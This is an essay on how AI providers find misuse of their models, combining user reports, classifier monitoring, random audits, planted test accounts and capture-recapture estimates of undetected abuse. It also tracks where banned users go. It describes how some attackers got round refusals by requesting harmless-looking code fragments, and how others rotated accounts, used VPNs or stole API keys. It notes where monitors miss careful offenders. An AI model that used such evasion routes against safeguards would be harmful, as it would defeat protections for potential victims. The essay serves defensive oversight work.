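US law requires providers to report crimes against children but not a plan to shoot people at a school. A separate federal law allows, but does not require, communications providers to disclose a customer's messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. OpenAI's policy on emergency requests uses similar language.

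Europe has gone further. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may have happened already or may only be likely to happen, and the article doesn't require it to be imminent. An attack planned for eight months later, as at Tumbler Ridge, could therefore fall under the duty if a reviewer had read enough to suspect it. (This rule, too, applies only to hosts.)

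A duty like this begins only when the provider becomes aware of something it must report, and Article 8 prevents the authorities from making it look for such things. It is unclear whether a high classifier score counts as awareness if no employee has read the conversation. If it does, a provider might have to report thousands of innocent people, which would give it a motive to raise the score at which conversations are flagged. Otherwise, a provider can avoid the duty by having nobody read the flagged conversations. A provider that fears penalties may report too much, as American banks do, or deliberately avoid learning about misuse.

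## Combining the two and estimating what both miss

A provider that both takes reports and monitors its traffic can use each method to improve the other. The monitoring team can use a report to decide what to search for, and may find a whole network behind the one account somebody complained about. The provider can also compare what the two methods found to estimate how much misuse both missed, though the estimate can easily be far too low.

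### What a single report can start

In the example of the letter about a supplier's new bank account, a bank's report might lead the provider to one customer, whose payment card is linked to four more accounts writing such letters. The provider can close all five accounts, warn banks about the other bank account numbers in the letters, and use the text to retrain its fraud classifier.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two real cases of this kind. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led the company to an account that was using Claude to write pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI sent the other tip, about someone who had resumed banned activity on its platform. Anthropic then found a user in Kenya who was having Claude write political tweets in batches of 50. In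 both cases, Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

These were two of the nine influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion) in that report. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection and investigations. Anthropic chose which cases to include, so two in nine doesn't measure the share of misuse that outsiders find. Outsiders also did more than send tips, since All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who the people were. Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once the content is published.

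A report can also lead a company to start monitoring. The technology news site 404 Media found that executives at OctoML, which generated images for the model-sharing site Civitai, had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML then introduced an image filter, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

False reports can spoil this process. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote about a campaign against Hui Bo, a critic on X. The operators claimed that they provoked Hui into arguing and then filed thousands of reports against the replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they sent the reports, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. If a provider trained its classifier on reports like these without checking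 them, the classifier would learn to flag victims of harassment.

Appeals can correct both methods if the provider records whether a classifier or a report started each case. If a novelist wins an appeal against a classifier's flag, engineers can add the flagged dialogue to the harmless training examples. If several customers named by the same reporter win their appeals, the provider can give that reporter's next complaint less weight. But appeals never reveal misuse that both methods missed. Reports, like chargebacks in card fraud, provide labels only for harm that somebody noticed. A classifier trained mostly on reports will therefore get better at finding fake pictures of actresses than of schoolgirls, because the pictures of actresses are noticed more often.

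### Four questions for choosing the mix

How much to rely on each method depends on how bad the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, whether somebody outside can notice it and trace it to the provider, how rare it is, and how well software can recognise it.

Monitoring is better suited than reports to severe, irreversible harm, because most reports come after the damage. Meta also used severity to decide what to keep scanning for. Reports are more useful when outsiders can see the harm and trace it. When a harm is rare, most flags will be wrong, so the provider usually needs a second check before punishing anyone.

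| | CSAM uploads | Sexual images of real people | Help with serious cyberattacks | Sharing a paid account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Severe; copies may circulate for years | Severe; hard to undo once posted | Severe; nobody can take back stolen data | Slight; costs the provider some revenue |
| Can outsiders notice and trace it? | No | Often notice, sometimes trace | Notice the break-in, rarely the AI | Rarely, and few would care |
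| How rare? | Very rare among uploads | Common if the service allows it | Rare | Probably common |
| Can software recognise it? | Known images, almost perfectly; new ones, less well | It can see the content but not the consent | Often, but it confuses attackers with defenders | Roughly, from logins |
| Suggested mix | Scan all uploads | Block automatically and handle reports quickly | Monitor accounts, review flags, use specialists' tips | Wait for a complaint |

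The best argument against scanning uploads for CSAM is that it checks everyone's pictures while many offenders can avoid it. Bengio and colleagues report that the most common tools for making such material with AI are modified open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. Scanning a hosted service can't detect that use. But relying on reports would miss almost all of the uploads, and hash matching does little harm to innocent users. The objection is stronger against classifiers for new images, because an employee may have to look at a family's photographs to learn that a flag was wrong.

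Rather than rely on reports alone for sexual images, a provider can refuse them automatically and leave bans to a reviewer, who can take account of a complaint from the person shown. Software can't detect consent, so an automatic block also refuses performers, couples and artists who have permission. This harms them, but refusing an image usually does an adult much less harm than publishing one without consent. Under the rule that weighs these harms, a block therefore needs much less certainty than a ban.

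Waiting for specialists' reports has some advantages when the misuse is a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes hackers whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT refused. They asked instead for harmless-looking pieces of code, such as code for handling browser passwords, and probably assembled the pieces elsewhere. Monitoring for such requests will flag many honest programmers. Security firms can supply evidence unrelated to the code. In at least one of OpenAI's cases, the email address used for a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

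Outside reports can come too late to stop an attack. Anthropic describes an attacker who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, long before a security firm would have published anything. A probe like the one Alfano and colleagues tested could flag such an attack while it is happening. Since defenders will trigger the probe too, the provider should have someone review the account before banning it, and could pause the riskiest actions in the meantime.

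Lending an account to someone else is a minor violation. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) compares AI services' rules on this and on opening extra accounts to collect free credits. If two flatmates share a $20 subscription, the provider loses at most $20 a month and can limit the loss with an ordinary usage cap, so it has little need to search for them. However, reselling access begins with the same violation and makes monitoring by account much less useful. The provider can look for accounts used on fifty devices and ignore those used on two, without reading anyone's conversations.

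### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish. This is capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives its simplest form, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. If the first catch has n₁ members, the second has n₂, and m appear in both, the total is about

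N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose monitoring finds 900 misusing accounts, outside reports find 60, and 40 accounts are on both lists. The estimated total is 900 × 60 / 40 = 1,350. Monitoring caught about two thirds of them, the same share as it found of the reported accounts, and reports caught about 4%. Together the two methods found 920 different accounts, which leaves about 430 that neither found.

The overlap is small, so chance could affect the estimate. Monitoring could plausibly have found 40 of the 60 reported accounts with a true detection rate anywhere from about 54% to 77%, which puts the total between roughly 1,160 and 1,660. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives 1,340.

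A much larger error can come from assuming that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. Careless offenders break this assumption because both software and victims notice them more easily. The following invented population has 11,000 misusing accounts and produces almost exactly the same lists.

| | Accounts | Found by monitoring | Reported | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
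| Careless users | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 40 |
| Careful users | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 11,000 | 900 | 60 | 40 |

The formula still gives 1,350, so the provider would believe it was catching two thirds of the misuse when it was catching 8%. Calculating the total separately for each group would help if the provider could tell the groups apart. The formula would correctly give 1,000 for the careless users. It would give no estimate for the careful ones, because it would have to divide by an overlap of zero, but this would mislead the provider less than a wrong estimate.

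The estimate can also be too high. If monitoring mostly catches malware and victims mostly report scams, the overlap might be only 2 accounts, and the formula would give 27,000.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested such estimates on AI agent actions missing from incomplete logs, in cases where the true total was known. In the main experiment, where logging components really failed, the 95% interval (the range that should contain the true total 95% of the time) contained it in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks.

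In simulations, Theodoro then made two of the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third log couldn't record. The interval now contained the true value in only 19% of trials but was barely wider than before, so nobody could have detected the problem from the output. With three lists, a statistician can allow for some dependence between pairs, but still has to make an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

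Feeding reports into monitoring makes the two channels dependent too. Suppose monitoring found 20 of the 40 shared accounts only because a report had told the team where to look. Excluding those 20, monitoring found 880 accounts, 20 of which were also reported, so the estimated total rises to 2,640 and monitoring's share of it falls to a third. A provider using this method must therefore record what each channel found before passing those findings to the other. Retraining a classifier on old reports also makes it more likely to find the kind of account that people report, and recording when each channel found an account can't remove that effect.

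Whoever makes the estimate must also decide what to count. Weaver and Collins (2007), in *Fishing for phishes*, applied capture-recapture to two collections of phishing reports. They grouped attempts that behaved alike instead of counting every web address, because one scam can involve many addresses and reports may favour certain kinds of phishing. AI providers have the same problem with accounts. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. If monitoring had found one of these accounts and a report had named another, the two lists of accounts would have shown no overlap, even though both methods had found the same person.

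Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes an estimate of this kind in its published enforcement figures. They could calculate one from records they presumably already have, but it would be most useful as a warning. If monitoring had independently found only 10 of 60 cases confirmed from outside reports, the provider would know it had a problem even without knowing the true total.

### Random audits and planted accounts

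A more direct method is to review a random sample of the accounts that nobody flagged or reported. This works well for common violations but poorly for rare ones. In the earlier example with 10 million accounts, the first check missed 100 misusing accounts, about one in 99,000 of those it did not flag. A random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 3,000 had been missed, so the detection rate could still be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

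At ten minutes an account, one person would need more than 25 years to read enough accounts to expect to find three of the missed ones. A provider could instead sample mostly from accounts that scored just below the threshold. If 80 of the 100 missed accounts were among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones, a sample of 10,000 from that group would contain about eight of them. The other 20 would still be almost impossible to count. Both approaches would require employees to read the conversations of people nobody had accused of anything.

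Software could read most of the sampled conversations. OpenAI already uses samples of roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model to estimate how often its own models misbehave. Providers could estimate misuse by customers the same way, as long as the auditing model doesn't miss the same kinds of misuse as the monitor.

Anthropic carried out one very large audit after discovering that it hadn't been monitoring some of its traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from the company's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the remaining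 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is reassuring about the 62, but the random sample came from transcripts the model had already flagged. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would have been a better test of what Claude Sonnet 5 missed. In the month the gap closed, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an API key through a flaw and were using models outside their assigned work. It contained this within 90 minutes, though the route had been open for several weeks.

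Planted tests avoid the rarity problem because the tester knows how many cases there are. A provider could have trusted staff open 100 ordinary-looking accounts and act out known scams without telling the reviewers. If the system flagged 80, its detection rate for those scams would probably be between 71% and 87%. Staff could also send test reports, as CCDH's researchers did with OpenAI. But as with laboratory tests, real offenders may behave differently from the testers, especially the careful users in the earlier table.

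Outsiders can run similar checks on anything public, but not on private chats. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes GPTracker, a system that continuously collected custom chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store. Researchers scored the chatbots with a language model, checked results by hand and identified thousands that broke the rules. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, AI Forensics tested popular image tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and found weak safeguards against intimate images.

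Companies do give some outsiders more access. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation METR among those that have evaluated its models. But testing what a model can do doesn't measure how many customers misuse it unnoticed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not done so.

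Regulators have mostly asked for information. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four AI companion services, including Character.AI, to answer detailed questions about how they protect children. ChatGPT will face independent audits under the Digital Services Act. An auditor could ask OpenAI for a random sample of unflagged conversations or the results of planted tests. Either would be much more informative than a description of its software.

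### Where banned users go

Closing an account prevents harm only to the extent that its owner stops, slows down or gets worse results elsewhere. Many banned users try to come back. OpenAI says scam centres very often change some details and try to restart after a ban. Anthropic expected the person with 29 accounts to return and built detection for that. People can also get around country-wide blocks. OpenAI (2026) banned a group that had reached ChatGPT from China through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

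Some banned actors move to a competitor. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had disrupted to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. It made the connection only because Anthropic had published details. Each company could truthfully count a ban, but adding their totals would count the same group twice.

In the clearest case of a refusal failing to stop an operation, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on local computers.

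OpenAI found posts that matched the campaign, but hardly anyone had looked at them. The most-viewed meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, social platforms had also removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which may have limited the damage more than ChatGPT's refusal did. The user still had access to ChatGPT after the refusal, so OpenAI learned what happened next, which an immediate ban might have prevented.

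A provider can't ban someone from a model that runs on that person's own computer. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a banned user who had been asking ChatGPT to fix the code of a surveillance tool. The code mostly referred to Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, as the model that would do the analysis. OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone had deployed the tool, so it couldn't say what the ban had achieved.

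The effect of Civitai's May 2025 ban on models made to imitate real people is harder to interpret. Civitai imposed the ban under pressure from payment companies and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described it as a serious setback for people making sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face after the ban. Both articles can be right, because a model can be available for download without being used. The number of images people made before and after the ban would settle whether it was a serious setback, but neither article's account of the ban includes those figures.

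Enforcement on Hugging Face was also incomplete. After journalists identified users who shared nudification tools there, the site removed some or all of their content, but most of the users appeared to keep their accounts, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

Some offenders don't regard an open-weight model as an equal substitute. Anthropic describes criminals who stole its customers' API keys and used them for further attacks, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free. One group tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model by more than a dozen routes. The criminals may have wanted free computing power or to hide behind the key's owner, but the attempt to reach an unreleased model suggests that they also wanted better results. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were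 less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If an attacker needs the strongest model, a successful ban may therefore delay them by months rather than stop them permanently.

A provider can allow for displacement when it counts the harm its bans prevent. Suppose it bans 100 scammers, each of whom would have stolen $1,000 over the next month. Thirty give up. Fifty return with new accounts after a week, so each steals about $250 less. The other twenty switch to an open-weight model and steal 20% less. The bans then prevent $46,500 of harm that month, less than half of the $100,000 the provider would count if it assumed that every banned scammer stopped.

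Allowing for displacement also raises how sure a provider should be before it bans someone. In the earlier table of costs, a ban averted $500 of harm and made sense above an 80% chance of guilt. If displacement cancels the same share of the benefit here, the ban averts about $230, and the provider needs to be about 90% sure, because the cost of a wrongful ban to an innocent customer stays the same.

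These shares are invented because no provider has published the real ones. Providers could start by reporting how many banned users they or their partners found again within 90 days. That count would be a minimum, since it would leave out everyone who came back unnoticed or moved to a model on their own computer.
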